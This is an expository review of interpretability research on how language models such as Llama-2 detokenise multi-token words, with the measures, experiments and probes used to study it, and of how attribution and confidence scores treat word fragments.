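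Feucht and colleagues use "Calgary", which the tokeniser splits into "_Cal", "g" and "ary", to explain the minus sign. The drops in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Vector at | Token to recover | Sign | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| _Cal | two tokens before "_Cal" | − | 0.1 |
| _Cal | the token before "_Cal" | − | 0.1 |
| g | the token before "_Cal" | − | 0.1 |
| g | _Cal | + | 0.8 |
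| ary | _Cal | + | 0.8 |
| ary | g | + | 0.8 |
| ary | ary | + | 0.8 |

The whole word's score is (3.2 − 0.3) / 7 = 0.41. If we score only "g" and "ary", then "_Cal" lies outside the sequence, so we subtract its two drops of 0.8. The total becomes 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.1, and the score is −0.1 / 5 = −0.02, which is lower than the whole word's.

The algorithm divides up a document by scoring every possible sequence, then repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring one that doesn't overlap with those already kept, until it has covered the text. Feucht and colleagues ran this on 500 Wikipedia articles and averaged the scores of all multi-token sequences that came up more than once. This gave 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7B and 892 for Llama-3-8B.

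Llama-2's highest-scoring sequences include "franchises", "intermittently", "North Dakota" and "northernmost", but also "enn State", presumably cut from "Penn State", and "0 Women". On a different collection of text, a row of 72 equals signs ranked fourth. Of Llama-2's Wikipedia sequences, 44.9% were multi-token words or names. Some of the rest could be real units of another kind and some are plainly mistakes, but there is no reference list for determining how many of each there are.

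The method's main weakness is that it misses most multi-token words. The Llama-2 list contained only 1.6% of those in the articles. Some of the shortfall probably comes from the procedure, since a word that occurs only once can't make the list. The result also depends on the choice of layer 9. With layer 5, 13, 17 or 21 instead, the share fell to 0.2% or 0.3%. The list therefore gives examples of what may be in the inner lexicon but can't be used as an inventory of it.

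Only 5% of the sequences on Llama-3's list were multi-token words or names, and many were longer, such as "by per capita income", "gold medalists" and "of New South Wales". Feucht and colleagues link this to Llama-3's larger vocabulary. The model receives more words as single tokens, so the units it still has to assemble are more often phrases. If they are right, a larger vocabulary shifts the mismatch between tokens and units of meaning from words to phrases rather than removing it. But the two models also differ in their training, and the score may work less well on Llama-3.

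### Why the last fragment matters for explanation

Both sets of experiments suggest that the model represents a word at its last fragment. We would expect this, because a transformer processes text from left to right. Feucht and colleagues give the example of "Space", which could be the start of "Space Needle" or "Space Jam". Until the model reaches "Needle", it has no basis for adding information about Seattle. There are exceptions. After "The", "E" and "iff", a model may already have enough information to identify the Eiffel Tower.

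These findings don't show that the rest of the model reads the word from that position. Feucht, Todd and colleagues tested this in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) by studying how models copy words from earlier in a text. Attention in each layer consists of many heads, which run in parallel and compute their own weights. The researchers looked for heads that raise the probability of a word's second fragment before the model has written the first. If "waxwing" is split into "w", "ax" and "wing", such a head raises the probability of "ax" when the next token should still be "w", so it is probably carrying the whole word.

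These whole-word heads tended to attend to the last fragment of the word they were copying. Other heads copied one token at a time and attended to the next token to be copied. When the researchers disabled the whole-word heads in Llama-2-7B, the model got worse at translating words and giving synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. When they disabled the token-by-token heads, it could no longer copy nonsense, but it could still translate.

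With 32 of the token-by-token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it should have copied. It changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and left out "not without pleasure". Disabling the whole-word heads had similar effects in three other models, although the results for the token-by-token heads were less clear in one of them, Pythia-6.9B.

A model can use a word's meaning without reproducing its exact tokens. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, found a similar separation between meaning and tokens in a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They stopped the words around a name from attending to it, then asked the model for the name. Almost half the time, the model gave a different form of the right name, such as "George" for "Orwell".

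Reading a split word at its last fragment has since become a convention. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probes models for word identity and grammatical form, does so based on this earlier work. The convention shows how widely researchers accept the finding, but it doesn't test the finding independently.

A label on an earlier fragment therefore describes a word that the model has only partly read. At the second fragment of "northeastern", the model has read only "nort", and at the third only "northe". Unless the context makes the word predictable, the vectors there can't represent "northeastern", however good the method for reading them. At the last fragment, the right label is "northeastern" rather than "astern". The layer matters too, because the vector may not yet represent the word in the earliest layers, and decoding becomes less successful again in later ones.

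Decoding a vector partway through a word can yield a different, complete word. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) applied the repetition test to every fragment of a word instead of only the last. The tokeniser of the model studied splits the name "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". From the vector at "ay", in the first layer, the model could produce "Lay", an English verb unrelated to the name. It could produce "Layla" only from the vector at "la", in the fifth layer.

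Mehta and colleagues found such intermediate pieces in several languages, and concluded that the inner lexicon doesn't simply separate words from non-words. One plausible reason is that a model must process the next token to determine whether a fragment is the last, so at "ay" the word might already be complete. Their test is lenient, however, because it counts any output that begins with the right piece, so "Layer" would also count as "Lay". A success shows that the vector combines "L" and "ay", but not that "Lay" is a unit with its own meaning.

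### Whether a word that can't be decoded is absent

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words that Llama-2-7B never reproduced might not be in its inner lexicon. In a later experiment with a similar prompt, they decoded 72.9% of the multi-token words they tried from Wikipedia, 58.3% from biomedical abstracts and only 16.0% from Arabic Wikipedia. They take the Arabic figure as a sign that the model lacks many Arabic words. The lower figures for biomedical and Arabic words are consistent with this, since both are probably rarer in the training text.

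But the repetition test requires the exact fragments, and the copying experiments show that a model can represent a word's meaning without them. If a vector represented George Orwell and led the model to write "George", the test would count it as a failure. Words split into many fragments are also harder to reproduce, because the model has to get more fragments right, and tokenisers tend to split Arabic words into many.

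Differences between methods are another reason for caution. On the same model and similar English text, the repetition test recovered 77.4% of multi-token words and the erasure list contained 1.6%. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but a gap that large can't be due to what the model contains. Mehta and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem with four Qwen3.5 models. Decoding generally worked better in larger models, but the four-billion-parameter model fell below the trend. The researchers suspect that this model tended to start writing out its reasoning instead of repeating the word, in which case it could have represented the words that decoding missed.

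Some failures seem to be real. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split single-token words in two and measured how closely the last piece's vector, near the end of the network, matched the whole word's vector. They call this closeness canonicity. Llama-2-7B does well when "advanced" is split into "ad" and "vanced", and predicts continuations such as "technology". When the word is split into "advance" and "d", which makes more sense to a person, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet". The model's predictions go wrong along with its vector, so the fault can't lie only in the measurement.

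The example also shows that whether a word is in Llama-2's inner lexicon depends on how the word is split, as well as on the word itself. The model has a token for "advanced" and can rebuild the word from one pair of pieces but not from another. Busigin and Pinter argue that the model computes each word by a continuous process rather than looking it up as a separate entry. On that view, it makes more sense to ask how well a model has formed a word on a given occasion than whether the word is in its lexicon.

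Even canonicity can miss a word that the model represents. In the lowest-scoring fifth of splits, the model's most likely next token still matched the one for the whole word 24% of the time, compared with 78% in the highest-scoring fifth. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model might represent a split word in a different but equally effective form, which would be scored as a partial failure on their measure. Like any comparison with a whole-word token, canonicity also can't be used for words that lack one, such as "northeastern".

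Successful decoding is therefore good evidence that a model represents a word, but a failure alone is weak evidence that it doesn't. That evidence is stronger when the model also behaves as though it had misread the word, as with "advance" and "d". For most of the words that Llama-2 failed to repeat, nobody has reported checking whether the model behaves this way.

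## How a model joins fragments, and when it fails

When Llama-2 processes "northeastern", it starts with four separate vectors and, if the process succeeds, forms a vector for the whole word at the last fragment, "astern". Researchers call this detokenisation. It needs at least two steps: attention brings information about the earlier fragments to "astern", and the model then combines it with "astern" to form the word. Busigin and Pinter tried to identify which parts of the model do this, and in which layers.

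### Measuring whether the pieces became a word

Their measure of success is canonicity, which compares the vector a at the last piece of a split word with the vector b for the same word as a single token. They take both vectors after the second-to-last layer and compute

canonicity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction. Busigin and Pinter stop at the second-to-last layer because the last layer reshapes the vector to predict the next token.

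They also compared what the model predicts after the pieces with what it predicts after the whole word. If p(v) is the probability of token v coming next after the whole word, and q(v) is its probability after the pieces, the divergence between the predictions is

Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

which is 0 when the predictions are identical. Of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, the second to last was the one where the cosine best tracked this divergence, with a correlation of −0.86.

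The divergence is only 0.05 for "ad" + "vanced", the split of "advanced" that works, unlike "advance" + "d". Other words show the same contrast:

| Input | Canonicity | Most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| shown | – | in |
| sh + own | 0.96 | in |
| show + n | 0.29 | ights |
| cried | – | out |
| c + ried | 0.92 | out |
| cr + ied | 0.29 | ie |

Busigin and Pinter picked these examples from the words with the largest gap between their best and worst splits, so most words will show a smaller difference. Still, "show" + "n" fails even though, like "advance" + "d", it is the split a person would find easier to understand. The last piece is probably part of the reason. Hardly any word except "advanced" and its relatives contains "vanced", whereas "d" and "n" can begin thousands of words. After "show" + "n", the model's top prediction would complete the word "nights".

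But the last piece can't be the only reason, because Llama-2 joins "po" + "or" well and "err" + "or" badly.

### Separating attention from the feed-forward layer

Busigin and Pinter built their main experiment on pairs like this one, in which one split works, the other fails, and the two share either their first or last piece.

| Shared piece | Split that works | Canonicity | Split that fails | Canonicity |
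|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | po + or | 0.91 | err + or | 0.48 |
| First | fo + lder | 0.94 | fo + od | 0.51 |

When two words share their last piece, the model starts with the same vector at that position in both runs, so any later difference must come from the first piece through attention. When they share their first piece, the model attends to the same first piece in both runs, so the difference must start with the last piece. The researchers collected more than 6,000 pairs of each kind for Llama-2-7B.

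They then used activation patching. In the "poor" and "error" pair, for example, they took the output of one component at "or" in the successful run and copied it into the same place in the failed run. They let the model finish and measured how close the resulting vector came to the vector for "poor". Averaged over the pairs that share a last piece, this closeness was 0.44 without any copying and 0.91 in the successful runs themselves. Copying the attention output of Layer 1 raised it to 0.69, which closes

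(0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44) = 53%

of the gap. (The researchers number layers from 0, so Layer 1 is the second layer.) No other single component had as large an effect on these pairs. The model's predictions changed too. Its most likely next token matched the one for the copied word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. When the copied output came from an unrelated word, the figure was 3.9%.

In pairs that share their first piece, copying the same attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because the attention outputs in the two runs were already nearly identical, with an average cosine of 0.95. The small effect therefore doesn't show that attention is unnecessary for these words. Copying the output of Layer 1's feed-forward layer closed 53% of the gap.

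Busigin and Pinter conclude that attention brings in information about the first piece and the feed-forward layer combines it with information about the last. The evidence is stronger for attention's role than for the feed-forward layer's. The experiment doesn't establish whether the feed-forward output copied from "folder" already represents the whole word or mostly carries information about "lder" that later layers combine with "fo".

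Attention also carries information between the words of an ordinary sentence, so the researchers repeated the copying on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". Copying closed 6.2% of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Three of the layer's attention heads account for most of the effect, together closing 39% of the gap. At this stage, the attention output carries some information about the first piece but very little about the whole word. The three heads' output has an average cosine of only 0.053 with the whole word's embedding.

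All of these splits were artificial. The researchers acknowledge that detokenisation may matter most for rare words, technical terms and names, which tokenisers do split in practice. It is not yet known whether Llama-2 joins "northeastern" in the same way.

### Longer words and other models

A model needs more layers to join a word split into more pieces, but the increase is not proportional. Busigin and Pinter copied the whole running vector at the last piece, one layer at a time, and noted when this closed 80% of the gap. It did so by Layer 2 for words in two pieces, Layer 5 for three pieces, and Layer 6 for six pieces.

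Longer words take relatively few extra layers because the middle pieces pass information along. For example, "ant" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" and "part" + "ic" + "ipa" + "tion" differ only in their first piece. The researchers took the middle vectors from a failed run and put them into a successful one. Since the middle pieces are the same in both, any damage must come from what those positions had picked up about the first piece. Canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words. Each middle position mattered for two or three layers, about a layer later than the position before it. So for a few layers, the vector at "ic" also holds information that helps the model tell "anticipation" from "participation".

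The same two steps appeared in all twelve models the researchers tested, but the number of layers varied a great deal. The best predictor was the model's positional encoding, the method by which it represents the order of tokens. In learned absolute encoding, the model adds a separate learned vector for position 1, position 2 and so on. Rotary encoding (RoPE) and ALiBi instead build the distance between two tokens into the attention calculation. The table gives the first layer at which copying closed 80% of the gap:

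| Positional encoding | Models | Two pieces | Three pieces | Four pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | Llama-2-7B, GPT-J, Gemma 2, three Pythia models | 1–3 | 2–5 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| Learned absolute | two GPT-2 models, two OPT models, GPT-Neo | 5–10 | 8–14 | 11–17 |

GPT-J and the larger OPT model are similar in size and use the same tokeniser, yet GPT-J reaches the threshold at Layer 1 and OPT at Layer 10. Busigin and Pinter suggest that a model with relative distances can attend directly to the previous token, while one with learned positions must first identify that token. They haven't tested this explanation, and GPT-J and OPT also differ in their training data. None of the twelve models has more than 7.1 billion parameters, and much larger current models could behave differently.

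### How GPT-2 finds the matching fragment

Attention helps only if it picks out the right earlier tokens. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) studies how the smallest GPT-2 model does this in its first layer. The analysis uses the model's learned weights, mostly without running the model on text.

This is possible because the first layer's input is simple. At position i it is the token's embedding eᵢ plus a position vector pᵢ. Leaving out rescaling and some constant terms, an attention head with weights W gives the earlier token j the score

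(eᵢ + pᵢ) W (eⱼ + pⱼ)ᵀ = eᵢWeⱼᵀ + pᵢWpⱼᵀ + eᵢWpⱼᵀ + pᵢWeⱼᵀ.

The first term on the right depends only on which two tokens are involved, and the second only on their positions. The researchers could therefore compute the first term for a fragment such as "iens" against all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. In head 7, "_sap" scored highest, which gives "sapiens", and "Al" scored second highest, which gives "Aliens". The same head links "Jackson" to "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", so it isn't specific to fragments. The position terms favour nearby tokens, so together the terms direct attention to nearby tokens that often occur with the current one.

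Kamoda and colleagues scored each head by how well its token term picks out pairs that are frequent in web text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 averaged 0.88, while head 1, which mostly favours another copy of the same token, averaged 0.40.

This analysis explains where attention goes, but not how the model forms a word from the information attention retrieves. In the two larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, copying the running vector after Layer 1 closed only 2.3% of the gap. If the small model is similar, its first layer finds the matching fragments well before the model has joined them. The method also depends on GPT-2's learned position vectors, so it doesn't apply directly to models with rotary encoding.

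### Predicting a failure from the early layers

If the early layers do most of the joining, their vectors should already show whether it has worked. Busigin and Pinter tested this with a simple probe. They ranked split words by canonicity, took the top fifth as successes and the bottom fifth as failures, and averaged the vectors at the last piece in each group. The direction from the failures' average to the successes' average is

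d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / |μ_success − μ_failure|.

The probe scores a new word by how far its vector extends along d. In Llama-2-7B they used the vectors after Layer 2.

The AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, was 0.94 for words in isolation and 0.97 for split words in Wikipedia sentences. A direction learned from isolated words also separated successes from failures for different words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91. Across the twelve models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 in isolation and from 0.86 to 0.99 in sentences.

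The probe would probably work less well in practice than these figures suggest, because the researchers left out the middle 60% of words, which are the hardest to classify. The sentences were natural, but the words in them were still split artificially. Like canonicity, the probe also misses words that the model represents in another form. Busigin and Pinter suggest using such a probe to flag tokenisation failures before a model finishes its answer. It would first need to be tested on words that tokenisers split in ordinary use, with some other way of telling whether the model had understood them.

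### Whether the model looks words up or works them out

Kaplan and colleagues think the model stores words in its feed-forward layers and retrieves them. On this account, attention first combines the fragments at the position of the last one. The combined pattern then activates a stored representation of the word, which the feed-forward layer adds to the running vector.

They tested this by decoding what each feed-forward layer adds when the model processes a misspelled word. In 70% of cases, at least one layer's output matched the correctly spelled word, usually a few layers before the running vector did. They then split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the feed-forward outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in only about 5% of layers. The share of words they could read from the running vector fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of outputs at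 random had almost no effect.

The method itself causes some of that fall, because the researchers deleted the outputs that looked most like the word and then checked whether the vector still looked like the word. Their test with capital cities avoids this problem. When country names were split in two, Llama-2-7B named the right capital 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers deleted outputs at random and to 41% when they deleted the outputs that matched the country. This is good evidence that the model uses what these layers add. But it doesn't show that the layers retrieved a stored word, because they could have computed the same vector from the fragments.

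Busigin and Pinter favour computation over retrieval. They multiplied the output of Layer 1's feed-forward layer by a factor α. Average canonicity was 0.78 at α = 0, which removes the output, rose smoothly to 0.95 at the normal value of α = 1, and declined beyond that. They argue that retrieving separate entries would produce a threshold or a step, so the smooth rise rules out retrieval.

The experiment does not establish that conclusion, because it changes the layer's output after the layer has produced it. Even if the layer looked up a stored vector m and added it to the running vector x, the sum x + αm would turn gradually towards m as α increased, so we would expect a smooth curve on either account. A better test would change the layer's input gradually, for example by blending the signals from "po" and "err", and check whether its output jumped from one word to the other.

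The two accounts are also closer than they seem, since Kaplan and colleagues don't think of the lexicon as a list with one entry per word. The accounts still differ on whether the model has learned something specific to each word or applies a general operation to the pieces.

Different models may join fragments in different ways. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, tested how far simple addition can explain whole-word vectors. They took 3,432 English words that have their own token, cut each in two, gave the pieces to a model separately and added the two resulting vectors. They used most of the words to fit a single rotation that brought these sums as close as possible to the whole-word vectors. They then checked, for each remaining word, whether the rotated sum was closest to the right word's vector.

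Addition worked well at all depths in Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse. In Falcon and Qwen2.5 it worked in the early layers and got worse later. In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 it worked moderately well for the embeddings but barely worked after that. When these models received both pieces together, the sums matched the whole words well in the middle layers. Peng and colleagues suggest that Llama either combines pieces in a more complicated way or has memorised more of the combinations. In Gemma 2, much of the information about a word is available from its pieces even when the model has never processed them together. That fits composition better than retrieval, but the researchers supplied the addition and the rotation themselves, so the model may not use either.

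### Text split in unusual ways

If models can rebuild words from unfamiliar pieces, they should also be able to handle whole texts split in unusual ways. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the questions at random or into single characters. The models generally did worse with finer splits. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

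Unusual splits sometimes helped. Tokenisers often group the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so that "1000000" becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

These models had all been further trained to follow instructions. Models without that training responded to input split into single characters with misspelt and often incoherent text, such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Some of their replies still showed that they had understood the question. Zheng and colleagues found signs that both kinds of model represent the input as text with spelling mistakes. A model trained only to continue text keeps making mistakes, while one trained to answer questions writes a normal answer. So a model can produce nonsense after an unusual split even though it has joined the pieces well enough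 to understand them.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, examined what happens inside models that receive single characters. At each layer, they compared the vector at every character with the model's token embeddings and kept the five closest tokens. Their recovery score is the share of the text's normal tokens that appear anywhere in these lists. The table gives each model's best score at any layer, and its accuracy on a set of school science questions:

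| Model | Accuracy, normal tokens | Accuracy, single characters | Recovery score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 53.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 69.9% |

All three models rebuild many of the normal tokens, and Yang and colleagues found similar patterns with random splits. But the recovery score poorly predicts how much accuracy a model will lose. Qwen has the lowest score and loses the least accuracy. The pattern is clearer within a model family, where larger models recover more tokens in their early layers and lose less accuracy. Despite the name "word recovery", the score counts tokens, so if a tokeniser normally splits a word into fragments, rebuilding those fragments counts as a success.

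To find out whether models use the recovered tokens, the researchers removed them. For each normal token, they took the direction w that the model associates with it in its output and subtracted that component from the vector h at each of the token's characters:

h − (h · w)w.

Accuracy fell sharply when they did this from an early layer onwards, and hardly at all when they started late. They conclude that models need the recovered tokens early on to understand the text. But starting earlier also changes more layers, which could do more damage whatever direction they removed.

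In their experiment on attention, they gave a model the question "What is the capital of France?" in single characters and stopped the six letters of "France" from attending to one another. The probability of "Paris" fell from almost 1 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. The model still favored capital cities but could no longer reliably identify the country.

Nearly all of this research used English. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated the behavioural tests in 27 languages. With random splits, average performance fell by about 24% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11% in Qwen3-8B and 10% in Gemma-3-12B. It fell significantly more in languages that the tokeniser already splits more finely. In Llama, for example, performance in German, French and Portuguese dropped substantially as the splits became finer,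 while performance in English was more stable. Some extra training on varied splits of English text made the models more robust in other languages too.

Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Malayalam, out of the main comparison. Qwen's tokeniser already cuts words in these languages almost into single characters, so there are few other ways to split them.

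## Importance and confidence scores for single fragments

Language models often rebuild a word from its fragments, but many tools for explaining a model's output score each fragment separately. These tools use attribution methods, which score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. If the input contains "northeastern", a bar chart of Llama-2's token scores has separate bars for "_n", "ort", "he" and "astern", but none for the whole word.

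Confidence scores also apply to fragments rather than whole words. A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so a word written in three fragments has three probabilities, and anyone who wants a single score for the word has to combine them. For both importance and confidence, the ranking of words can be wrong even when every fragment's score is correct.

### Removing a fragment

The simplest attribution method, leave-one-out, removes one token and measures how much the output changes. Let v be the output we want to explain, such as the probability of the model's answer. The score of token i is then

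v(all tokens) − v(all tokens except i).

Removing a fragment can turn a word into a different one, while removing a whole word usually leaves a gap in the sentence. "Unhappiness" without "un" is "happiness", which means the opposite. Without "h" it is "unappiness", which a model may well treat as a typing error, in which case "h" scores almost nothing. "Patrolling" without "pat" is "rolling", and if the tokeniser includes the preceding space in a word's first token, "police patrolling" becomes "policerolling". If the model accepts only text, its tokeniser splits the remaining string again, so removing one fragment can change the others.

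Some methods replace the token with a placeholder. This keeps the other tokens in position, but it puts a symbol in the middle of a word, where one probably never appeared in the model's training data.

Two widely used methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, remove many random combinations of tokens. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, describe both as fitting a formula of the form

output ≈ φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … ,

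where zᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it isn't, and φᵢ becomes the token's score. The formula treats each token as adding a fixed amount, whichever other tokens are present. That suits fragments badly, because "ort" can't contribute to the meaning of "northeastern" when its neighbours are gone.

Fragments also make it harder to find which parts of a text matter. Suppose 3 of the 20 words in a text matter. There are 1,140 possible sets of three words, so finding the right one takes log₂ 1,140, or about 10 bits of information. If the tokeniser cuts every word in two and the method treats the 40 fragments as unrelated, it has to find the right 6 fragments among about 3.8 million possible sets, which takes about 22 bits. Karakaya and Ercetin prove that when each run of the model supplies only a limited amount of information, a method with too few runs will almost certainly fail to find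 the right set. They apply this to images cut into smaller and smaller segments, but the same counting applies to text.

### Gradients and attention weights

Gradient methods measure how the output responds to a tiny change in a token's embedding. This avoids strings like "policerolling", but the changed embedding doesn't match any token's, so the score doesn't measure how the output would change if the text contained a different fragment.

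These methods return one number for each dimension of the embedding, so each token gets thousands of numbers. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares two ways to reduce them to one score. If uₖ is the number for dimension k and there are d dimensions, the options are

(1/d) Σ uₖ and √(Σ uₖ²).

If a token's values on two dimensions are 3 and −3, their average is 0 and the square root of the sum of their squares is about 4.2. This square root is never negative, so it can't show that a token counted against the output. Scoring a split word also requires combining its fragments' scores. Adding up scores that are never negative favours words with many fragments, even if each fragment's score is mostly noise.

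Attention weights are another source of scores, as Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. These weights are likely to highlight the fragment "astern" rather than the whole word "northeastern", because the model gathers a word's content at its last fragment.

### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among the players. In attribution, the tokens are the players and the model's output is the winnings. For a text of M tokens, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, give the score of token j as

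φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · (v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)).

The sum runs over every set S of tokens that leaves out j. |S| is the number of tokens in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those tokens are available. Equivalently, j's score is how much the output rises when j is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the tokens one at a time. The scores of all the tokens add up to the total change in the output.

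Suppose a word of four fragments adds 1.0 to the output when it is complete and nothing otherwise, while another word is a single token that always adds 0.4. When tokens are added one at a time, a fragment of the long word raises the output only if it is the last of the four to be added. This happens in a quarter of the possible orders, so each fragment gets a score of 0.25. The single token gets 0.4 and ranks first, although the long word contributes two and a half times as much.

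The calculation also relies on text that rarely occurs. Of the 16 possible combinations of four fragments, 14 are incomplete words. The scores for "northeastern" therefore depend heavily on the model's output for strings such as "northe" and "ortastern".

An even split doesn't show how the fragments work together, either. If any one of the four were enough for the model to recognise the word, only the first one added would raise the output, and each would again get 0.25. Whether the model needs one fragment or all four can depend on how the method treats missing tokens. Jullum and colleagues define v(S) as the output we would expect given the tokens in S, averaged over likely values of the others. On that definition, "appiness" has nearly the same value as "happiness", because hardly anything else could come before it. If the method deletes the missing tokens instead, the model may need all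 of them.

A score for pairs can separate the two cases. For fragments a and b, with all other tokens present, compute

v(a and b) − v(a only) − v(b only) + v(neither).

If the output is 1 only when both are present, this gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If either is enough, it gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1.

In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested scores of this kind on models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. He planted rules in their instructions, such as classifying a medical note as an emergency if it contained either of two code words. On these either-or rules, code words made up 71% of the words that leave-one-out ranked in its top two, compared with 100% for KernelSHAP. Pairwise Shapley scores correctly identified the rule as either-or in 82% of cases when computed from each probability p, and in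 all 28 cases when computed from its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Removing one of two sufficient words hardly changes a probability close to 1, but the log-odds still show the loss. His code words were whole words, but redundant fragments would pose the same problem.

### Adding, averaging or taking the largest

The usual repair is to combine the fragments' scores into one score per word. In the example with the four-fragment word, where the right answer is 1.0 and the competing word scores 0.4, the common rules give these results:

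| Rule | Applied to Shapley values | Applied to leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Maximum | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The columns differ because leave-one-out gives each fragment the full 1.0, since removing any one of them eliminates the word's whole effect. Gradients can do the same. If the fragments enter the model's calculation as a product, x₁x₂x₃x₄, with each x equal to 1, the derivative with respect to each is also 1. Adding the four scores therefore gives the correct total for Shapley values but counts the word four times in the other methods. If any single fragment is enough to produce the word's effect, leave-one-out gives all four a score of 0, and no rule for combining those scores can recover the word's contribution.

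Published work uses all three rules. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums Shapley-based scores because a sum preserves the total. *More Than Words* (2021) uses the mean in a study where people judged highlighted text, so that a word like "ailments", which the tokeniser had split into "ai", "lm" and "ents", would appear as one unit. *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the maximum when it compares scores with words that people marked as important.

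The mean is a poor choice for Shapley values because it divides a word's total score by its number of fragments. This would particularly affect languages such as Amharic, where tokenisers cut words into many pieces. The maximum ignores negative scores, so a word with fragments at 0.6 and −0.6 gets 0.6 even though its contributions cancel out. Words with more fragments also have more chances of a high score by luck. When researchers average token scores over a sentence, as in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025), a word split into four fragments counts four times.

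### Grouping before scoring or after

We can also treat the word as a single unit, removing or keeping all its fragments together, instead of combining their scores afterwards. The word's score can then differ from the sum of its fragments' scores, even with Shapley values.

*DePass* (2025), which presents an attribution method, uses the sentence "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", where the tokeniser splits the name into "Catal" and "onia". Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model predicts "Europe" if it has the word "continent" and at least one of the two fragments. Call the fragments a and b and the word "continent" c, and let the output be 1 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails. There are six orders in which the three can arrive:

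| Order | Token that raises the output to 1 |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | c |
| a, c, b | c |
| b, a, c | c |
| b, c, a | c |
| c, a, b | a |
| c, b, a | b |

So c gets 4/6, and a and b get 1/6 each. The fragments of "Catalonia" add up to 1/3, half the score of "continent". If we score "Catalonia" as a unit, each word gets 1/2, because the output needs both words and each arrives last in half the orders.

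Jullum and colleagues prove that the two procedures agree under two conditions. The model's output must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group of features:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … ,

and the groups must be statistically independent. The example breaks the first condition, because the effect of "Catalonia" depends on "continent". Ordinary language breaks both, since words modify one another's meaning and make one another more or less likely.

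They see no reason to prefer the sum of the fragments' scores, because it doesn't in general give the true Shapley values of the groups and takes longer to compute. With M units to score, the formula has 2^(M−1) terms, so scoring 20 words instead of 40 fragments makes it about a million times shorter. The sum is still a valid measure of what a word contributes when its fragments can be removed separately, while the group score measures what the word contributes when it is either present or absent as a whole. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) allows for both definitions. The group score is usually more relevant to someone who wants to know how editing the text would change an answer, since people rarely delete a single fragment such as "onia".

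The scores for a word's fragments can add up to the score for the whole word. The Owen value, which *Dimensions of Power* (2026) describes, first divides the output between groups and then divides each group's share among its members. This is equivalent to counting only the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. Four such orders remain in the table: c raises the output in (a, b, c) and (b, a, c), and a fragment raises it in (c, a, b) and (c, b, a). "Catalonia" therefore gets 1/2, and its two fragments get 1/4 each.

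### Confidence in a word

When a model writes a word in several fragments, the probability of the sequence is the product of the fragments' probabilities, each conditioned on the fragments before it. If these are 0.01, 0.9 and 0.95, the product is about 0.0086. Researchers often convert a probability p to surprisal, −log₂ p, which is higher for less predictable words. This word has a surprisal of about 6.9 bits.

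Many tools instead report the average surprisal per token, which is 2.3 bits here. A one-token word with probability 0.1 has a surprisal of 3.3 bits, so the average makes the split word look more predictable than the one-token word, although it is nearly twelve times less likely. Almost all the surprisal comes from the first fragment, and the other two lower the average because they were nearly certain once the first appeared.

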